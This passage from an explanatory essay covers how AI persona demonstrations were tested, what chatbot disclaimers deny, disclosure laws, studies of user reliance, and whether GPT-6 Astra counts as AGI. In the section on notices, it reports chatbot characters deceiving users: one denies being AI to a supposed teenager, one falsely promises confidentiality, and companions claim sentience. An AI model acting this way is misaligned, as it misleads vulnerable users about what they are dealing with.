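Someone who tested a model only as Pip would therefore underestimate it. Overestimating it is less likely, because a prompt can bring out an ability the model already has or add information, but simply telling the model that it is brilliant does neither. A tester should try several prompts and report the results for each.

### Better evidence

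A fair test of Leta would need tasks that were not in GPT-3's training text, preferably ones that require several steps, such as planning a real bridge for a given river and budget. The Binet–Simon questions had been available in English since 1916, so GPT-3 may have been trained on them.

The tester would also have to decide in advance which answers count, for example by scoring only the first reply to every question. Another option is to collect five replies to each question and report how many are correct, which also shows how reliable the system is. Thompson took a step toward this from about Episode 37, when he began showing a recording of the full text conversation at the end of each video. He also offered researchers the original logs. This makes it easier to see what he left out, but he still chose the questions.

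Somebody other than Thompson or Lemoine should write the questions and mark the answers, because Thompson sold a newsletter and consulting services and Lemoine wanted to convince his colleagues. The markers should see only the written answers, without the avatar or the host's reactions, and mark answers from people in the same way. The examiners could also give GPT-3 the same questions without the persona. If it did equally well, the line about the sum of all knowledge would have changed only the way Leta talked.

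## Why persona demonstrations carry disclaimers, and whether they work

Thompson tells readers of his Leta page to consider Leta and GPT-3 "very, very good text predictors only", like the software that suggests the next word on a phone. On the same page, he claims that GPT-3 would easily beat some people with an IQ of 150 on relevant parts of an intelligence test, and that AI has been smarter than him since 2020. After OpenAI withdrew the model in July 2023, he announced that Leta had "passed away" and told readers where to leave condolences. Readers could come away from these statements with very different ideas of what Leta is.

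The comparison with a phone works as a *disclaimer*, a statement that accompanies a system and denies something specific an audience might infer about it. But it isn't clear what Thompson is denying, because he makes the comparison when asked whether Leta is conscious, and his answer begins "I'm not sure."

### What the notices deny

Makers of chatbots and robots deny at least five different things:

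- Some deny that the system is a person. By December 2024 every character on Character.AI, an app where users design characters and chat with them, carried the note "This is an A.I. chatbot and not a real person", according to The Verge's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*.
- Some deny that it is conscious. The companion app Replika has an undated help page that says its chatbot "doesn't have thoughts, feelings, or self-awareness". In June 2022 the company's wording was "Replika is not a sentient being or therapy professional", as quoted by Dave (2022), in *It's alive! How belief in AI sentience is becoming a problem*, a Reuters article.
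- Some deny that it is generally intelligent. In November 2017 Ben Goertzel was chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, the company behind the talking humanoid robot Sophia. "None of this is what I would call AGI," he said of the robot's software, in an interview that National Geographic later quoted.
- Some deny that it is reliably accurate. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in July 2020 that "The GPT-3 hype is way too much" and that the model "sometimes makes very silly mistakes", according to *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, an article in MIT Technology Review. ChatGPT has carried the shorter warning that it "can make mistakes".
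- Some deny that it is speaking non-fiction. Character.AI's note continues "Treat everything it says as fiction", and an older version said that "everything characters say is made up". Hanson Robotics describes Sophia as, among other things, "an evolving science fiction character".

None of these denials implies another. Character.AI's note that its characters are not people would also be true of an AGI. A system could meet Gubrud's definition of AGI without being conscious, or be conscious without being AGI. Silly mistakes don't rule out general intelligence, since people make them too. Nor does a note that a character's words are fiction, since a highly intelligent novelist could put the same note on her books.

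Calling a system a text predictor describes how it produces output, but not how capable it is or whether it has a mind. Jason Rohrer built Project December, a website where people could chat with characters based on GPT-3. He told DevNews that "all it does is complete text", and in the next sentence described the result as a conversation with "what seems to be a conscious entity". He accepted Thompson's description of the technology but still suspected that a mind was there.

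The table shows which denials each statement makes explicitly.

| Statement | Not a person | Not conscious | Not AGI | Not reliably accurate | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leta page | Yes | Unsure | No | No | No |
| Goertzel on Sophia, 2017 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sophia's company website | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Altman on GPT-3, 2020 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Replika help page | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
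| Character.AI note, 2024 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT warning | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Only Goertzel explicitly denied that his system was AGI, and he did so in an interview that people who saw Sophia on stage might never see. Seven examples are too few to show how common such statements are, but nothing in them suggests that "not AGI" is a standard notice. The companies were mostly addressing other worries. A Replika user, for example, is more likely to wonder whether the companion has feelings than whether it could do most paid work.

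### Why makers issue them

The best-documented reason for the disclaimers is that audiences attribute too much to these systems, as ELIZA's users did. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters in 2022 that the company received a handful of messages almost every day from users who believed their chatbot was sentient. She said these users were not "crazy" and compared their belief to a belief in ghosts. If a handful means five, that is about 1,800 messages a year from roughly a million active users. The number of believers could be much higher, since most would have no reason to write to the company.

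These users generally knew that they were talking to software, so a notice that Replika is not a human would not have corrected them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks, distinguishes between treating a system as a social partner without thinking it has human characteristics and believing that it has an inner life. Replika's denial of thoughts and feelings addresses that belief, but the review points out that the label "AI companion" presents the product as a social partner.

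Makers may also add disclaimers because they know how much of the performance came from people, as Thompson did when he selected Leta's answers. Hanson Robotics says that Sophia's prepared speeches combine scripted dialogue with AI that a technician moderates, and that writers sometimes write her words as they would a character's. *Sophia Robot*, an essay by the robot's lead character writer, says that "her celebrity belied her reality".

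This is a good reason to tell an audience how a demonstration was made, but there is little evidence that it leads makers to deny AGI or consciousness. Thompson discusses his "cherry picking" and his text-predictor comparison under separate questions and doesn't connect them. Telling an audience that writers prepared a speech is also more useful than a general denial, because people who know only that Sophia is not AGI might still think Sophia composed the speech and treat it as evidence about the software.

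Makers may also use disclaimers to repair or protect their credibility after someone has claimed too much. Sophia received Saudi citizenship in October 2017, and her creator, David Hanson, had called her "basically alive". In January 2018 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called her a puppet with "zero understanding of what it says" and complained that her makers were deceiving people, as The Verge reported. Goertzel replied through Business Insider that he had never pretended Sophia had human capabilities and that Facebook's systems were narrow AI too.

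Goertzel denied that Sophia was AGI two months before LeCun attacked the robot, so he wasn't responding to LeCun, although other people had already criticised its citizenship. He had mixed feelings about correcting the public. In The Verge's *Sophia the robot's co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017), he argued that thinking AGI had already arrived was a smaller mistake than thinking it never would. His statement to a reporter could reassure other researchers, while the robot on stage kept giving audiences the impression he found useful.

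Altman's motive is harder to judge. OpenAI planned to start selling access to GPT-3 later in 2020, so it stood to benefit from excitement but also risked disappointing customers. In the same remark, he promised that AI was "going to change the world", so he was lowering expectations for GPT-3 but not for AI as a whole.

### Platform rules and the law

Developers who build on another company's model must accept its conditions. Rohrer's Project December included a friendly character, Samantha, and let users make their own. It became widely known in July 2021 through a newspaper story about a man who had used it to imitate his dead fiancée. When Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity, the company raised concerns about misuse, including that users could make characters racist or sexual. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that Rohrer refused its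 terms, which included an automated tool to monitor conversations. OpenAI then began cutting off his access, and on 1 September he posted what he called Samantha's "death sentence".

The dispute shows that a platform can force a developer to change a persona or lose the model behind it. It doesn't show that platforms are responsible for "not AGI" notices, because the reported terms covered monitoring and misuse. Rohrer was still free to tell a reporter that if sentient machines were not here yet, "we're as close as we've ever been". The Next Web's *I can't believe I have to say this* (2021) criticised the remark and argued that such claims from apparent experts make the public more likely to trust other unsafe products, such as cars that can't really drive themselves. The article gives no evidence of that effect from chatbots, but the worry explains why OpenAI might have cared what its customers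 said.

Consumer law gives companies a more direct reason to be careful. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a robot lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. A company that claimed without evidence that its product could do most human jobs might face a similar complaint.

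A disclaimer may not protect a company whose persona contradicts it. Consumer Federation of America's *Mental Health Chatbot Complaint* (2025) objects to therapist characters on two services, including Character.AI. One character told a user that "of course everything you say to me is confidential", although the companies' terms allowed them to use the conversations for purposes such as marketing. These are a campaign group's allegations, not a court's findings. Still, notices are weak protection when users read the character's promise in the conversation and may never open the terms.

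Some governments now require disclosure by law. The main rules say the following:

| Law | Applies since | What the company must tell users |
|---|---|---|
| New York's law on AI companions | 5 November 2025 | That they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours if it continues |
| California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | That the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled; users known to be minors also get a reminder, and a suggestion to take a break, at least every three hours |
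| China's rules on human-like AI services | 15 July 2026 | That they are dealing with an AI; the draft of December 2025 also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | That they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious |

All four provisions concern whether the user is dealing with a machine. None requires a company to state that its system lacks general intelligence, and a company that had built an AGI would have to give users the same notice. The laws also came too late to explain most of the examples in this section. Sophia, GPT-3 and Leta appeared years before any of the laws applied, and Character.AI rewrote its notes in December 2024 under pressure from the press and two lawsuits.

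### Do notices change what people believe?

Most of the quantitative experiments concern trust in a system's answers. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants read paragraphs of advice under different disclaimer conditions and rated each one, producing 378 sets of ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.94 for trust and 4.04 for how likely the information was to be correct. Participants generally found the advice credible regardless of the condition. Yet their ratings of how much the disclaimer had influenced them averaged 3.25 and varied widely. People's reports of being influenced are therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether their trust changed.

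High trust is reasonable when the advice is good, so a useful notice has to do more than make people suspicious. Suppose an assistant gets 80 out of 100 answers right, and a notice makes a user reject ten of its answers at random. On average, she will reject eight right answers and two wrong ones. Researchers call the better outcome *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

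*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer and two other interventions with 400 people. They answered logic questions from a law-school admission test or estimated quantities in pictures, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could change their answers. One group got the advice alone, one got it with a fixed disclaimer about the model's limitations, and two got it with other interventions, such as highlighting of uncertain passages. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

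Information about the particular answer seems more promising than a standing disclaimer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained visible inconsistencies. Explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. The experiment didn't compare sources with a standing disclaimer, so it can't show which works better. But a source gives the user something specific to check, unlike a general warning that the system "can make mistakes."

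Repetition may also weaken a notice. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that users can become desensitised to disclaimers over time, and suggests using different colours for different levels of warning. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* proposes showing notices only when errors are especially likely, which would make each notice more informative if the developer could predict when that was.

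Attachment is a different problem, because people can become attached to something they know is a machine. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue that the reminders required in New York and California could fail or do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument, published in February 2026:

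1. The laws assume that people who remember they are talking to a machine will become less attached to it.
2. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots already know this and become strongly attached anyway.
3. People may confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and won't judge them, and confiding tends to increase closeness. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment.
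4. Some users are sad that their companion isn't human. Reminding an isolated person of this could make them feel more alone, and in extreme cases could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

The strongest part of the argument is the point about what users already know, which makes reminders unlikely to greatly benefit adults who chose a companion app. The warnings of harm are less certain because Laestadius and Campos-Castillo wrote an opinion paper, not a report of an experiment on reminders. They base the link to suicide on the final message of a young person who wanted to join the chatbot in its reality. That is a serious reason for caution, but it can't show how often a reminder would have this effect. They call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them, for example during an emotionally intense conversation.

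One experiment complicates the claim about confiding. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports that people revealed modestly more about themselves to a chatbot introduced as human, even when they knew it wasn't. If people confided only because they were talking to a machine, that introduction should have made them more guarded. Perhaps they like both the safety of a machine and the manner of a person, in which case a disclaimer would have to counteract everything else in the product that suggests a person.

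Character.AI's disclaimers compete with its characters' claims. In December 2024 it had a chatbot named "Therapist" with the tagline "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy), while a yellow box warned that "this is not a real person or licensed professional". In a test by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action, a supposed 15-year-old talked to a character based on the American football player Patrick Mahomes. When the teenager said his mother thought it was AI, the character replied that she must be losing her mind. One exchange is little evidence of how often this happens, but a short note above the conversation is a weak counter to a character that denies being AI.

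In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters (Fortune, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting laws*, 2025). The ban shows that the company no longer relied on notices alone to protect teenagers. It doesn't prove that the notices had failed, because the company was under legal and political pressure.

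Replika handles contradictions better on its help page, where it warns that the chatbot may claim to be sentient and explains that its training rewards realistic replies. A user who has read this has an explanation ready when the claim appears. But telling users afterwards can backfire. Kuyda said that users could suspect the company of hiding something when it dismissed their belief that their chatbot was real. She once spent 30 minutes with a man who thought his Replika was suffering from emotional trauma, and told him that this couldn't happen because "it's just an algorithm". Dave doesn't report whether the man believed her.

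None of these experiments tested whether a "not conscious" or "not AGI" notice changes how much of a mind people attribute to a system. Suitable measures already exist. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), participants rated their attachment to an AI each week on seven scales from 0 to 100, including whether it "really understands me", and answered separate questions about AI consciousness at the end. A similar study could randomly assign people to see no notice, a "not human" notice or a "not conscious" notice. It could also ask what jobs they thought the system could do, since people might stop attributing feelings to a chatbot but still overestimate its abilities.

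### When a notice goes out of date

Even a disclaimer that people believe can mislead them if the system has changed. GPT-5, for example, earned more than twice as many points as GPT-4 in the ten-domain test. "Only a text predictor" describes both models equally accurately, so users can't learn from it that GPT-5 does much better at mathematics.

Thompson's comparison with a phone keyboard understated the abilities of even the model he had. In July 2020, a web developer had already used GPT-3 to produce page layouts from descriptions such as "a button that looks like a watermelon". By September 2024, when Thompson last updated the Leta page, it also included a prompt for recreating Leta with GPT-4. A visitor who used that prompt could reasonably assume that the comparison applied to GPT-4 too.

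A notice that understates a system is arguably safer than one that overstates it when the system only gives answers. Someone who underestimates a chatbot may miss out on some help, but someone who overestimates it may follow bad medical advice. The argument is less convincing when the system can act through tools. An office manager who thinks of a model as a phone keyboard, which can't send money, might connect it to the company's email and bank accounts without setting any limits.

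The defender could also say that "only" refers to a lack of mind rather than a lack of ability. In that case the notice should deny consciousness directly, but Thompson was not sure enough to do so. Replika's notice is direct, but it bases its conclusion that the chatbot has no awareness on the fact that replies come from "patterns in data". Whether that follows is a philosophical question that better test performance would not settle, so this kind of notice doesn't become outdated the way a statement about ability does.

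Denials of AGI can become outdated, and they depend on the definition. Hanson Robotics says it has built 24 versions of Sophia, so a statement from 2017 may not describe the software in a later version. Goertzel didn't specify a definition in the remark that National Geographic quoted. A useful denial would include the version, the date, the definition and an important task at which the system had failed.

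The maker of a recorded demonstration can avoid most of these problems by describing what happened. A notice on an early Leta video could read: "This conversation took place in 2021 with a chatbot built on GPT-3. The host chose the questions and asked some of them again. A separate program recognised the pictures." These statements would stay true however good later models became. A live product needs a new notice whenever the company changes the model or gives it new tools, and users who have stopped reading the old notice may miss the new one.

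## Testing a claim: was GPT-6 Astra AGI?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day look back on it as the first AGI. Whether he was right depends on what Astra can do and on what he meant. Six questions help to check any claim of this kind:

1. Who is making the claim, and in what capacity? A formal announcement commits a company to more than an executive's personal opinion does.
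2. Which system is it about? It could be a model, a model with a particular harness, or everything the company has built.
3. Which definition of AGI does the claimant use?
4. What is the evidence, and does it come from this system or from another one?
5. Who gathered the evidence? A developer that tests its own model can choose which results to publish.
6. What result would show that the claim is false? If the claimant can't name one, no test can settle the matter.

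### Judging the definition

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sets out a framework called DAF-AGI, which rates definitions of AGI instead of adding another. Each definition gets a low, partial or high mark on five criteria:

- *Operationalizability*: whether the definition can become a test whose result competent people would agree on.
- *Generality*: whether it requires breadth, either across a range of subjects fixed in advance or through tasks for which nobody prepared the system. A definition gets a low mark if the claimant can pick the tasks.
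- *Explicitness on autonomy*: whether it specifies if the system must act on its own or may simply respond to prompts. Either answer can earn a high mark, but silence can't.
- *Reference standard*: whether it specifies the standard to reach. "Better than a human" gets a low mark until someone adds which human, and at what.
- *Procedural stability*: whether a result will mean the same thing later. The mark is low if someone can change the tasks or the threshold after seeing the results.

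| Definition | Testable | General | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching or beating people at most mental tasks (a composite of popular versions) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's grid of levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten-domain score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
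| Chollet's learning efficiency, tested with the ARC puzzles | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones deliberately gives no total. The marks measure how well a definition could settle a public dispute, not whether it fits the idea of intelligence. A definition of AGI as perfect scores on 40 fixed school exams could do well on most of the criteria, though few people would accept it.

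A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who can revise the rule. OpenAI wrote the Charter's definition and can revise it. No one is assigned to certify the result, and outsiders cannot appeal it. The company could gain from announcing AGI when it is raising money and from denying it when new regulation is likely. The audit is not scored, because someone who benefits from a claim may still be right.

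The framework is a useful checklist, but Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, gave all the marks, and concedes that no independent raters have tried it. Some marks are debatable. For example, the ten-domain score gets a high mark for testability, although Hendrycks and colleagues don't fix the questions.

Its best result comes from a made-up but familiar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. This claim uses the same standard as Hendrycks and colleagues, a well-educated adult, but omits their requirement that a system match that adult in all ten domains. A defender can reply that matching every domain is too strict. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument for a different definition, but wants the defender to choose that definition openly.

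### What Brockman, OpenAI and Huang said

At the press briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He also spoke about when people would later say AGI was created, adding, "I think it might be about this model." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era."

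A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Before the launch, he had agreed in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled. The AGI Society quotes him as saying in the same interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

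Brockman was therefore speaking as OpenAI's president at an official event, but giving a personal opinion. His view had changed since April, when he said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to" reach AGI. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes the September statement as a historical claim, like saying that the smartphone era began with a phone that lacked many later features. This reading is fair, but it makes the claim almost impossible to refute for now, because the claim becomes a prediction about how people will look back on Astra. Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, is more definite than Brockman was.

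On its launch page, OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and claims leading results in several fields. The term "AGI" appears there only in the names of the ARC-AGI benchmarks. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* also found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials.

On Sunday 6 September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on X, "AGI has arrived," and congratulated OpenAI on Astra. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he added that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more were coming. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the data centre in Texas and had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". But Huang had already said in March that AGI was here, and if he was right then,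 Astra can't have been its arrival.

Huang did not define AGI. The Next Web reports that Brockman used OpenAI's own definition, "systems generally smarter than humans", and attributes that wording to the company's Charter. But the Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and Brockman's quoted remarks at the briefing include neither definition.

Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics have reputations to protect, ARC Prize's tests matter more while AGI seems unfinished, and consultants can sell advice about AGI. These interests are good reasons to ask for evidence, but they don't show who is right.

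### Which tests had anyone run on Astra?

On 10 September, a week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's published results with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed. The society, which is associated with the annual AGI conferences, points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

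The evidence was uneven:

- ARC Prize had tested Astra independently on ARC-AGI-3.
- OpenAI had reported results on other benchmarks, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools (expert-level questions).
- For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only earlier GPT models. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it.
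- Other proposals need a robot. In the coffee test, for example, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. OpenAI's announcement includes no results of this kind.

Results from earlier models are weak evidence about Astra. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test with one prompt and failed with another, so a newer model with different training could easily do worse at seeming human, even if it were better at everything else.

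Evidence from a different model is a more serious problem. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI credited the proof to an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra then helped to *formalise* the proof, or rewrite it in a language that a computer can check step by step. Astra deserves credit for that, but formalising a proof is a different skill from finding one, so the result doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof. The discovery would be relevant to a claim that OpenAI had built AGI internally.

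The story of OpenAI's announcement also involves human mathematicians. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post published the next day, notes that hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his own progress with Levent Alpöge. Their work was based on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. Their project and OpenAI's both used Lean, a programming language for checking proofs.

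### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

In reply to Huang, Gary Marcus pointed to ten tasks from a bet he made with Miles Brundage at the end of 2024 about what AI could do by the end of 2027. Both men regarded success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality, the "G" in AGI.

| Task | Closest result OpenAI had announced for Astra |
|---|---|
| Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything | None |
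| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about the plot and the characters' motives | None |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | A 4.2% hallucination rate on an internal benchmark |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | ARC-AGI-3, which uses small, simple games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Praise from Harvey, a legal software company |
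| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert | Leading scores on coding benchmarks that set other tasks |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | None |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | None |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Two new results on the gaps between prime numbers |
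| Convert proofs from ordinary mathematical writing into a form a computer can check | Formalising the Navier–Stokes proof |

None of these results is the task itself. The last comes closest, but one proof is far from the arbitrary proofs the task requires.

The threshold of eight tasks is also higher than it looks, and almost no human could meet it. Three of the tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, so a system that did the other seven would still need to do one of these.

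### The verdict under each definition

| Definition or test | Verdict on Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence in the everyday sense of the words (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | Astra is broader and more capable than the 2023 models they had in mind |
| "Competent AGI" on DeepMind's grid | Not tested | The grid comes without a fixed list of tasks |
| 100 points across ten domains | Not tested | The project's published scores cover only GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
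| Above the human median in ten faculties | Not tested | Good tests for some faculties were still scarce |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as people | Not tested | ARC-AGI-3 covers only small, closed games |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (the Charter) | Not met | In November, Astra completed only 20.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to an acceptable standard |
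| "Generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI's other definition) | Not tested | It names neither the people nor the tasks |
| Turing test | Not tested | The passing results come from earlier models |
| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Not tested | The available results come from different tasks |
| Forrester's first stage of AGI | Met | By Forrester's own assessment |

Some conclusions are possible even though Astra wasn't tested. If Astra, like GPT-5, earned no points for storing long-term memories, it couldn't score above 90 on the ten-domain test. OpenAI's coding software lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of its work. These abilities would count in DeepMind's ten-faculty scheme but not in the ten-domain test.

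### The case for yes

The best argument for calling Astra AGI starts from criteria written before anyone had seen it. In August 2025 the research firm Forrester defined AGI as software that can autonomously pursue goals across different domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools. It predicted four stages and expected the first, "competent" AGI, between 2026 and 2030. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra has reached that stage. During the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, Astra wrote software libraries without being asked and used them to solve unfamiliar problems.

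ARC-AGI-3 also supports the case, because it was hard to dismiss as a test of memory. When the best models still scored below 1%, François Chollet said any rapid rise would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Astra's result came within six months. Astra has also produced new knowledge. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 240 apart, and OpenAI says Astra helped lower this limit to 186.

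Semafor reports that Mark Gubrud, the physicist who coined the term, considered AGI already here in the spring of 2026. Information Age reports that Sam Altman described it as "sort of" here. Astra does a wide range of intellectual work, much of it better than most people could. If "general" means broad, its remaining weaknesses don't refute the claim that it is AGI, because people have weaknesses too.

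### The case for no

The strongest argument against the label is that nobody has shown Astra can do most of what people do. The available evidence suggests that it falls short of OpenAI's own standard, the Charter. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete business workflows across several programs. Even Forrester accepts that Astra's learning "dies with the run" and calls its ability to collaborate "the thin leg". Toby Walsh told Information Age he would be very surprised if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

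Astra's improvement over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also uneven. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored about the same as Sol on a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and fell in the firm's ranking for workplace tasks. OpenAI's table gives Astra 61.2 on that index, Sol 60.9, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. After the firm revised the index on 7 September, Astra shared the lead with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 matched or beat Astra on both versions of the index, so someone who considers Astra AGI because of its general ability has to consider Fable 5.1 AGI too.

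Reliability is another weakness. Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's test was 51%, down from 92% for Sol. OpenAI's figure of 4.2% comes from a different, internal test, and on its own could give too favourable an impression. Two Stanford researchers also criticised OpenAI for changing published figures after the launch. For example, they say the hallucination rate was briefly changed to 2.0% before returning to 4.2%.

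Live Science also mentions that an early draft gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, not 99.9%. ARC Prize measured both scores at different levels of reasoning effort, and OpenAI states that it reports the best one, which makes the difference less suspicious.

Huxiu's argument that the continuing dispute proves AGI hasn't arrived is weaker, because people who define AGI differently can keep disagreeing about a system however capable it becomes.

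### Moving the goalposts

Forrester accuses independent experts of moving the goalposts from AGI towards superintelligence. Its main example is Marcus, who helped write the ten-domain definition but answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet. Forrester is right that the tasks are too hard, since a person of ordinary intelligence can't win a Nobel Prize. But the tasks are older than the ten-domain definition, so Marcus didn't invent them in response to Astra. He chose the harder of two standards he had already endorsed.

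Defenders of the strict standards can also point out that the early goals were demanding and already included physical and social skills. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes a 1970 prediction by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky that machines would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight.

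The standard for AGI can also be lowered. Forrester's definition requires autonomous action across domains, but its first stage of AGI requires only effective action "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system could therefore count as stage-one AGI without meeting Forrester's own definition.

DAF-AGI's stability criterion is a reasonable rule for both sides. It lets them change the standard if they announce the change and apply it to future systems, but not to reverse a result they have already seen. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a different safeguard, the Turing-AGI Test, in which a judge can design any task and doesn't reveal it in advance. This makes it hard for developers to prepare, but two judges could set tasks of very different difficulty.

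### Earlier claims about GPT-4 and o3

In March 2023, Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of AGI. Aguilera Briones observes that people largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. GPT-4 later scored 27 out of 100 on the ten-domain test.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 using a great deal of computing power. Some commentators called o3 AGI, but ARC Prize did not, because the model still failed some very easy puzzles. Four months later the released version scored 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at its medium setting, while people averaged 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The new puzzles exposed a weakness that the old ones had not, which is a good reason not to base a claim about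 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 alone.

### Superintelligence and the Riemann hypothesis

By November the argument had moved on to superintelligence. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, by then a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. NDTV (2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, responded that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed the world to the "Singularity".

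The proof has held up well. Alpöge published it in Lean. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to check that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology verified the work on his own computer and knew of at least three other verifications.

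On 21 November, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their certification covers the original hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version.

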